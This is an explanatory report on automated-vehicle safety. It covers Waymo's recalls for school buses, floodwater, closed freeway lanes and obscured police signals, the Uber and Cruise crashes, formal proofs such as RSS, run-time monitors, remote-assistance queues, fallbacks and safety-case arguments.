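American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side, passing near children who were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the regulator learned of the incident from a media report. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a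 week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

School buses are a routine part of city traffic and were well within Waymo's ODD. The software also responded correctly to this one at first. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its vehicles set off again. The software already included features to keep the vehicle from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. With these predictions, a vehicle waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The older features had not caused this behaviour before, so testing the new predictions separately could easily have missed it.

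In October, Waymo's engineers traced a rise in illegal passes to this fault. They wrote a fix, validated it and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he believed the updates had made the vehicles better than human drivers at this task, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

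The School Transportation News article *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations after Waymo told it on 5 November that the updates were in place. Some of those vehicles may not have received the updates yet. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, and Waymo tested two of its cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the district had recorded 24 violations since the start of the school year.

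A four-hour test was far too short to show that the problem was gone. In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Blad (2026) reports Peña saying that the fleet safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If the number was 3,000, the fleet would have had 60,000 encounters over 20 weeks of school. The 24 known violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta would then amount to roughly one in 1,800 encounters. Even if the two cars had passed 200 tests without a mistake, the 3/n formula would only have put their failure rate below 1.5%, or one in 67. Showing a rate below one in 1,800 would take about 5,400 tests without a failure.

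This estimate is very rough. Peña's encounters may include buses that were not loading, and districts without cameras on their buses could miss violations.

At least one violation after the fix had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant, a person who can advise the vehicle, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A software change that stops the vehicle from making way for the bus doesn't correct a wrong answer from a person.

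Some violations may also predate the fault. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports that the city's schools had recorded six cases since May 2025. Waymo says the behaviour covered by its recall began with the August release, so any earlier case must have had another cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents reported to the agency had occurred after the fix. The fix may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while reports from a growing fleet could accumulate for much longer afterwards.

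Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The 12 citations linked to the original fault came within about seven weeks. At that pace, Waymo would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. Unless enforcement changed, the vehicles have improved a good deal, but the improvement can't be credited to the November 2025 fix alone.

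### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected the water and registered that the section might be impassable, but the vehicle slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the vehicle into Salado Creek. Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city earlier that month, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports.

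The danger was foreseeable that day. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area and that the airport received 4.42 inches (11 cm) of rain. Waymo's rules evidently still allowed the vehicle to drive there, since the company narrowed its approved scope of operation the same day to exclude more of these conditions.

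The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and versions of the system going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years. Waymo describes it as a tendency to slow but not stop for floods on faster roads. A vehicle that stops on a fast road risks being hit from behind, and a developer has to decide whether that risk is greater than the risk of driving through the water at each depth. The filing doesn't establish whether this trade-off caused the behaviour.

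As an immediate remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. In ISO 21448 terms, it removed a known unsafe scenario from the ODD. This protects the vehicle only if the forecast and the map are right. If a water main bursts on a dry day, a vehicle with the same software may still slow down and drive into the water. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

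Limits on where a vehicle may drive also reduce service. Waymo stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio for weeks, its longest pause there, two months after opening. Flooding also interrupted its service in Atlanta. A suspension prevents further incidents but provides no evidence that the software has learned to handle water.

### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's vehicles repeatedly drove into freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring incidents. The table's information on the autumn incidents comes from TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

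| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six vehicles passed ramp closure signs and entered planned work zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how vehicles learned of and responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software from 16 June |
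| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents involving closed lanes | Narrowed its operating limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three vehicles drove through coned-off roadworks | Stopped all freeway driving after California banned it |

Waymo's spring repairs addressed the failures that had just occurred. In April the vehicles had missed signs at closed ramps, so Waymo focused on closures planned by road authorities. In May the vehicles drove between cones from the next lane, and Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the work zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June update improved recognition of work zones, gave them higher priority and made vehicles slow down if they might be in one. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June.

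By autumn, vehicles were entering closed lanes again. There were 11 incidents in the 40 days to 9 November, compared with at least 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The similar numbers suggest that the June update left much of the problem unsolved. They aren't enough to determine whether the update reduced the risk, which would also require knowing how far the fleet drove on freeways and how many closures it encountered in each period.

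The incidents also came in clusters. The 13 vehicles in the table's first two rows entered work zones on three days. Vehicles with the same software evidently failed in the same way at the same work zones, so the 13 incidents are closer to three independent failures.

Roadworks are foreseeable, but their layout varies from one night to the next. Infobae points out that robotaxis use detailed maps prepared in advance, and that a sudden change to the road can make these maps wrong. The vehicle must then work out from its sensors what a displaced cone, a temporary barrier or a worker's gesture means. A few tests with neatly placed cones would cover a catalogue's "lane closure" category but little of this variety.

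On 10 November, a Waymo came up behind a rolling roadblock, a closure with no cones. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California's highway police sometimes hold back traffic by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that crews can clear debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo tried to overtake the police cars and briefly used the shoulder before officers blocked that too. Hogan recalls being confused by the manoeuvre at first but slowing down and staying behind. Hogan did not need to be taught the rule for a rolling roadblock, because a police car with flashing lights was reason enough for caution.

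California's DMV then banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways. It called the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. TecnoAndroid reports that a DMV spokesman said the vehicles were banned because they had repeatedly entered work zones with people and equipment present. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide a few days later.

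On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had no final remedy yet and knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. These incidents would therefore not change Waymo's crash statistics. The DMV acted on the danger to road workers without waiting for a crash.

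### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over a collision from six months earlier. On 8 May 2026, one of its vehicles reached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. It stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the vehicle moved forward and collided with another vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

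The vehicle had recognised the signal, so it could have passed a test of hand signals. The failure required a new combination of two familiar elements, an officer's instruction and a blocked view. It also depended on the order of events, because an instruction to stop remains valid after the officer disappears behind a lorry, and the software has to retain it. Li and colleagues had shown with autopilots that software may act differently when it starts from the middle of a manoeuvre. Similarly, a test that began with the officer already hidden would have left out the instruction to stop.

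Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, too recently for the road record to show much about whether it works. Restaging the collision of 8 May would show only whether the software still fails in that one case, so testers could also vary how long the officer stays hidden, whether the officer returns to a different spot, and whether a colleague takes over.

### Foreseeable situations

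School buses, floods, roadworks and traffic police are familiar to ordinary drivers, and Waymo's developers had clearly thought about most of them. The software stopped for the bus, slowed for the water and obeyed the officer, but it mishandled these situations once they had begun.

A longer catalogue of scenarios would not necessarily have helped. If a catalogue included "school bus with its stop arm out" and counted the test as passed when the vehicle stopped, the Atlanta vehicle would have passed. To catch the fault, the test has to continue until the bus retracts its arm and include layouts in which the software calculates that the vehicle is in the way.

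In March 2018, an Uber automated test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated test vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system kept changing its classification of her, and with each change it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The person employed to supervise the vehicle was looking at a phone.

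Uber's requirements did not cover pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although that situation is easy to foresee, so software that met every requirement could still have hit the woman. Uber revised the system but sold its self-driving unit in 2020 without having opened a driverless service, so the revised system was never tested in one.

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so the pickup stuck out across two lanes. A Waymo predicted the pickup's path wrongly and hit it. Minutes later, another Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions the recall that followed, over errors in predicting a towed vehicle's movement.

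A developer could easily have left a badly towed pickup off a list of situations, but a vehicle doesn't need a category for one to keep its distance from a large object that is moving strangely. So few vehicles are towed this way that the road record can't show whether the repair works for them in general.

There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that most failures involved foreseeable situations. First, nearly anything seems foreseeable once it has happened. Second, developers must prepare for thousands of plausible situations and choose which to test thoroughly, but recall reports describe only the situations that went wrong.

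Common situations also produce more incidents. If a vehicle meets 100,000 school buses and mishandles one in 2,000, it has 50 incidents. If it also meets ten situations that nobody had thought of and mishandles half of them, it has five more. Most of the reports would involve school buses, even though the vehicle is a thousand times more likely to fail in a situation nobody had thought of. A list of recalls therefore can't show that unknown types of scenario are unimportant, but it does show that vehicles can still mishandle a scenario after it has been identified.

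### Human drivers in the same situations

People make many of the same mistakes. In the Austin incident of 12 January, the Waymo and five other vehicles passed the stopped bus. School Transportation News reports that the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses and now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. People also drive into floodwater, often enough that the US National Weather Service has run a campaign called "Turn Around Don't Drown" for years.

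The bus cameras record human drivers and robotaxis in the same way, which allows a rough comparison. At 7,000 passes a year, the district would have recorded about 3,500 in the half of the school year up to mid-January, and Waymo's 24 were 0.7% of those. Waymo's vehicles did as well as the average driver if they made up 0.7% of the traffic around those buses, and worse if they made up less.

Waymo's vehicles probably accounted for less than 0.7% of driving in Austin. They had driven 21.1 million miles there by June 2026, which would be 0.7% of the total only if all vehicles had driven about 3 billion miles over the life of the service. That is 3,000 miles for each of the city's roughly one million residents, while Americans average nearly 10,000 a year. Waymo's vehicles were therefore probably worse than the average driver at handling school buses that autumn, although they were much better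 at avoiding injury crashes. The estimate assumes that they encountered school buses about as often per mile as other traffic did. It also includes the weeks before the fix, so it doesn't refute Peña's claim about performance afterwards.

A similar rate can't be calculated for floods or closed lanes. That would require the number of times Waymo's vehicles came to a flooded road or a closed lane and responded correctly, and the same number for human drivers. Recall reports contain neither. Two vehicles in floodwater in one month could mean that the software nearly always drove in, or that it turned back hundreds of times and failed twice.

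Waymo can also update thousands of vehicles in two weeks to correct a fault, whereas a person who learns not to pass a school bus corrects only their own driving. The school bus fault had itself spread through a single software release.

Even a detailed account of one incident may not settle whether a person would have done better. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says its vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times as much energy.

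The comparison starts when the child came into view, with both drivers going the same speed. Blad reports that other children and a crossing guard were nearby, so a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. At 10 mph, a driver with the same brakes and reactions might not have hit her. NHTSA's investigation covers the part of the drive before the child came into view, including how Waymo intends its vehicles to behave around schools when children are arriving or leaving.

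## Proofs and run-time safeguards for untested situations

Developers can't test every situation in advance, so they also look for assurance that doesn't depend on having tested each one. A mathematical proof can cover every speed and distance, including those never tested. Run-time safeguards can detect that something is wrong while the vehicle is driving and make it slow down, stop or ask a person for help.

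### A proof about following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, offer one such proof in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They accept that no vehicle can be guaranteed never to be in a crash, since a car in the middle of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it. With their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), they aim to guarantee that the automated vehicle never causes a crash. The model expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, including not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

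For the first rule, the vehicle must keep at least this distance from the car ahead:

d = vρ + aρ² / 2 + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the vehicle's speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. The vehicle takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes no harder than B. The first three terms add up to the vehicle's longest stopping distance, and the last is the shortest stopping distance of the car ahead.

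Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The vehicle needs up to 69 metres to stop and the car ahead needs at least 39, so the safe distance is 30 metres.

The proof works by induction. The vehicle starts at a safe distance. If the distance ever becomes unsafe, the vehicle must respond within ρ seconds and then brake until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula guarantees that it won't hit the car ahead in the meantime. The vehicle is then back in a safe state, and the same argument applies to the next time the distance becomes unsafe. With several cars nearby, the vehicle calculates the response each one requires and follows the strictest.

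*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other head-on. The result holds for every combination of speeds, so nobody has to test them one by one.

### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee fails if the car ahead brakes harder than the vehicle assumes. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² in the example, the safe distance is 38 metres, and a vehicle following at 30 metres could hit it at about 35 km/h. Developers could raise the assumed braking rate B, but the vehicle would then leave larger gaps. In the extreme case, the vehicle would treat every moving car as stationary and stay 69 metres behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally with such gaps, and they want regulators to help set reasonable values.

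The formula also needs correct measurements. If the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s but the software estimates 25, it will calculate a safe distance of 30 metres when the true one is 44. On a wet road where the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², the safe distance could be 58 metres, so the software must also recognise the wet surface. If the software fails to detect the car ahead, it cannot calculate a safe distance.

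Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose handling sensing errors separately, by using independent sensing subsystems and checking them against recorded data. They aim for one death per billion hours of driving and say about 100,000 hours of data would be enough. The 3/n formula shows how this could work. A subsystem with no dangerous errors in 100,000 hours has an upper limit on its error rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and multiplying the limits for two such subsystems gives about 10⁻⁹. As with other redundant systems, this works only if their errors are independent.

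### How far formal methods reach

The RSS proof covers a driving rule. Proving a whole vehicle safe is much harder, because nobody can write down mathematically what every possible pedestrian looks like. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, support formal methods but acknowledge that existing methods don't scale to systems with complex machine-learned perception. They add that verification can guarantee safety only within a specified operating environment. For example, a proof that assumes dry roads doesn't cover flooded ones.

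In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate an autonomous system as a whole, because the problem is too complex for traditional model-based techniques. They also describe a shift from proving a design correct in advance towards checking the system while it runs.

Researchers have since made some progress with learned components. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes how to set a statistical limit on perception errors from recorded data, then construct a proof that covers every error within that limit. In the RSS example, if the measured distance were almost always correct to within 2 metres, the vehicle could keep 32 metres away instead of 30. The limit may not hold in conditions that differ from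 those in the recorded data, and the proofs are still difficult to scale up.

A more direct approach is to analyse the neural network itself. Bound propagation takes a range of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that the output can't leave. For instance, if x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1. If the network then replaces negative values with zero, the result must lie between 0 and 1, which we can establish without testing individual values of x.

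Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied this to small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They rendered the same view twice, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two images:

blend = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image)

Bound propagation covers every value of s from 0 to 1 in a single calculation. The researchers compared the possible change in steering with the largest change the car could tolerate. At 20 mph, a constant steering error of 0.84 degrees would use up the car's 67 cm of spare room in its lane in a little under two seconds.

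On one road, the calculation covered 133 camera positions in minutes. Testing every combination of ten disturbance strengths at each position would have taken 10¹³³ tests. The researchers also found that checking only the clear and fully degraded images could miss a network's worst case when it lay between those extremes. A network that passes in both clear weather and dense fog may therefore still fail in light fog.

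The networks had at most about 102,000 neurons, controlled only the steering and drove at a constant speed on two simulated roads. The guarantee covers only blends of the two images, and real fog at half strength may look different from a blend. Ghalan and colleagues tried a physical model of fog that reproduced the simulator's images reasonably well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog. They left out rain because the simulator renders it with a random element that a blend can't represent. The method can therefore prove properties of a network in conditions it was never driven in, but only after someone has described those conditions.

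### Watching the limits of the ODD

A vehicle can also check while driving whether the conditions for its guarantees still hold. An ODD monitor compares data from sensors, maps and weather reports with the developer's limits, such as minimum visibility. If the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, the monitor triggers a fallback. Waymo's weather limits after the flood recall work on the same principle.

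Fremont and colleagues consider it a major challenge to build monitors that raise few false alarms. A monitor also checks only the limits on its list, and that list might omit standing water.

Even inside the ODD, developers may have much more evidence for some conditions than for others. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as a windy night with rain, and keep a separate record for each. The uncertainty about a component in one situation is

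uncertainty = 2 / (observations + 2)

The uncertainty is 0.02% with 9,998 observations on calm, dry days, and 10% with 18 observations on windy, rainy nights. A developer could use these separate figures to restrict the vehicle to situations with enough evidence, although the method can't list a situation that nobody defined.

### Detecting what the software can't handle

Another kind of monitor checks the driving software for signs of error. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes one for a network that detects road users in lidar data, which record distances measured by laser. The monitor uses the network's internal activity over four frames to estimate whether the network has missed a road user in the area ahead.

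Using the network's own confidence instead did worse than guessing. The researchers think this is because frames with missed objects tend to be crowded, so the network is usually very confident about at least one of the other objects.

They measured performance by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen frame with a missed object gets a higher warning score than one without. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Theirs scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that looked at one frame at a time. In use, a monitor also needs a threshold for raising the alarm, and lowering it catches more misses at the cost of more false alarms:

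| Frames with a missed object that the monitor catches | Other frames that cause a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | at least 92% |

Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained a missed or badly located object. At the 95% setting, the monitor would raise the alarm on about 4,700 frames, nearly four in five. The recordings have two labelled frames per second, so a vehicle that stopped at every alarm would hardly move. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation and don't claim that it can ensure safety by itself.

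In an unseen scenario, the input may differ from anything in the training data. Recognising such inputs is called out-of-distribution detection. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) evaluates a detector for changes that make predictions of other road users' movements unreliable. When given the type of change to expect, the detector took 8.2 time steps to raise the alarm and had an AUROC of 0.95. Without that information, it took 12.4 steps and the AUROC fell to 0.895. The rate of false alarms stayed about the same.

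Unfamiliar objects cause similar difficulties. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes a system that classifies objects by whether they could harm the vehicle. Its score for harmful objects, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.79 on familiar data to 0.715 on data that included unfamiliar objects.

### Why detectors need unfamiliar tests too

Developers who rely on a detector need to know how often it recognises things that are new to both it and them, but they can test it only on examples that someone has collected or made up. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, describes a detector that learned from street scenes with objects from other photographs pasted into them. The tests used animals, unusual vehicles and debris. Good results on these would be weak evidence that the detector can recognise floodwater, which changes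 the road's surface rather than adding an object to it.

A detector that works well on one kind of anomaly may not work well on another. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error. Some detectors were useful for particular kinds but performed poorly overall. These tests didn't involve vehicles, but roads present at least as many kinds of anomaly.

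According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), the AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection can't show that a system failed to detect the main unfamiliar objects in an image. Testers therefore also need to count the objects it missed.

A fairer test is to leave some known types out of the detector's training and see whether it recognises them. If it catches all of 60 randomly chosen types, the 3/n formula gives an upper bound of 5% on its failure rate for such types. But all 60 come from an existing list, and the types missing from it may be harder to detect.

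### Stopping, pulling over and asking for help

When a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle can drive more cautiously, seek a minimal risk condition or ask a remote assistant for help. The robotaxi company Cruise had five levels of response to malfunctions, according to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. A vehicle with a minor fault finished its shift. With more serious faults, it completed its trip under stricter limits, pulled over, or slowed gradually while avoiding places like junctions. If the main driving system failed completely, the vehicle stopped quickly in its lane.

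*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that a minimal risk condition doesn't necessarily have the lowest possible risk. For example, a car that has stopped in a freeway lane may still be hit from behind.

Remote assistance works only if the vehicle detects that it needs help, the assistant answers in time, and the answer is right. The third condition failed in the Austin school bus incident of January 2026, when a Waymo sent the right question to a remote assistant, who answered it incorrectly. The first two conditions failed in separate San Francisco incidents.

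### When every vehicle asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

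Long waits can develop quickly when requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose a company's assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 30. If a power cut doubles the requests to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 vehicles are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant. Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the waiting times.

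Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. They did not work as well with a larger fleet in a larger power cut, because the vehicles shared a limited number of assistants. A test with one car at one dark junction would also have missed the problem, because it would have examined the car's driving and the assistant's answer but not the queue for assistants.

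Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have had to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the assistance system treats each vehicle separately.

Waymo eventually paused the service, told its vehicles to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began giving vehicles information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for help, but it also removes some human checks. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the vehicles would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could cut the power, block roads and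 interrupt phone networks at the same time, so vehicles might need more help when assistants couldn't reach them.

### When pulling over causes the harm

The second incident happened on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked only a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its left front wheel ran over her.

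What happened next was the fallback. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reconstructed the sequence:

| Seconds after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moved off again to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The software registered the wheel's unusual rotation as a fault and began to stop |
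| 8.8 | The car stopped for good |

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph. The software had detected a collision but misjudged where on the car it had happened. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used to locate the collision detected only one of the woman's legs, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified it as a side collision. After a frontal collision, the software would have made an emergency stop, but after a side collision it pulled over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error the software didn't recognise it as an acceptable place to stop.

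Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In ISO 21448 terms, this was a failure of the intended functionality, because the pull-over worked as designed in a situation it didn't suit. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. It had stopped for only a twentieth of a second, too short for anyone to intervene. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any collision, and says a vehicle shouldn't move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. He suggests that earlier criticism of stranded Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

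One safeguard did limit the harm. The software never recognised that a person was under the car, but it stopped the car because a wheel was turning abnormally. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to Koopman. A monitor for a general sign of trouble can therefore help in a situation its designers didn't foresee.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. It told NHTSA that its software could make a car try to pull over when the car should stay where it was, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Changing that response would not have helped in the power cut two years later, when stationary cars were the problem.

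### How much a fallback can reduce risk

Whether a fallback makes a vehicle safer overall depends on how often it prevents harm and how often it causes it:

remaining risk = R × (1 − d × f) + n × h

R is the risk that untested situations would pose without the fallback, d is the share of these situations that the monitor detects in time, and f is the share of the detected situations in which the fallback prevents the harm. The vehicle also makes n unnecessary stops, each with a risk h of causing an injury.

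Suppose untested situations cause 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, the monitor detects 60% of them, and stopping prevents the crash in 80% of those. The rate falls to 0.052 per million miles. If the vehicle also makes 100 unnecessary stops per million miles, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone, the total is 0.062, or 38% less than without the fallback. With 1,000 unnecessary stops, the total is 0.152, which is worse than having no fallback.

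Developers can count unnecessary stops on ordinary roads. Estimating d and f is much harder because they depend on situations nobody has tested. If the argument for releasing the vehicle relies on the fallback, it has to justify both numbers. Tests can help if they include collisions that the software misjudges and many vehicles requesting help at once.

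## Safety cases and approval rules

Before releasing an automated vehicle, a developer has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is sufficient, even though that evidence has gaps. One gap is that nobody can know before release how well the vehicle's fallback will work in situations that no test represented. Many developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

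A safety case starts from a claim, such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe on the streets of San Antonio". An argument divides this claim into narrower ones and explains why they together support it. Evidence, such as test results, supports the narrowest claims. The argument also relies on assumptions, which the developer accepts without proof and should write down so others can check them later.

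The main argument in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is that a system is acceptably safe because it meets its safety requirements and those requirements cover all the behaviour that matters for safety. Tests can show that a vehicle meets its requirements, but they are much less useful for showing that the requirements are complete.

### A safety case for standing water

Suppose a developer claims that its robotaxi does not drive into impassable standing water, defined as water deeper than 15 cm. The table shows a small safety case for this claim, with invented figures. For each part of the case, the last column gives a scenario that would defeat it and that the developer might not have thought of.

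| Part | Statement | Evidence | Unseen scenario that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The vehicle does not drive into water deeper than 15 cm | The three narrower claims | Water rises around a vehicle waiting in a queue |
| Assumption | Without precautions, the vehicle would reach such water once per million miles | Local flood records | Building work sends rainwater onto a road that never flooded before |
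| Routing claim | Fleet control keeps vehicles away from 90% of these floods | Forecasts compared with past floods | A water main bursts on a dry day |
| Detection claim | The vehicle recognises at least 95% of the floods it reaches | 60 test floods, none missed | Still water in an underpass reflects the lights and looks like dry road |
| Response claim | The vehicle stays out of at least 99% of the floods it recognises | 300 test approaches, no entries | A police officer waves the vehicle through |

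The numbers of tests come from the 3/n formula, since 3/60 is 5% and 3/300 is 1%. If the three precautions fail independently, the vehicle enters deep water at a rate of

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁹ per mile

or about once in 170 million miles.

It is doubtful that the forecasts and the vehicle miss floods independently. The floods that forecasts miss may be small and sudden, which may also make them harder for the vehicle to recognise. If it recognises only 60% of them, it enters deep water once in 25 million miles, nearly seven times as often as if the misses were independent. The 60 test floods would not reveal this if the testers chose large, obvious ones.

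More tests could correct the detection figure, but they would not help with the vehicle in the queue. That vehicle never drives into the water, so the main claim remains true even though the passengers are in danger. The developer has to change the claim, perhaps to "the vehicle does not expose anyone to deep water", and find new evidence for it.

Separating the claims still helps the developer tell which one an incident contradicts. The Waymo that floodwater swept away in San Antonio had detected the flood and registered that the road might be impassable. In this safety case, the incident would contradict the response claim, and better flood detection would not have prevented it.

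### How safe is safe enough

The developer must also decide whether one entry in 170 million miles is acceptable. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists several criteria for such decisions. One is to make risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the cost of another would be out of proportion to its benefit. Another, which has attracted growing attention, is a positive risk balance, meaning that the vehicle is statistically safer than human drivers.

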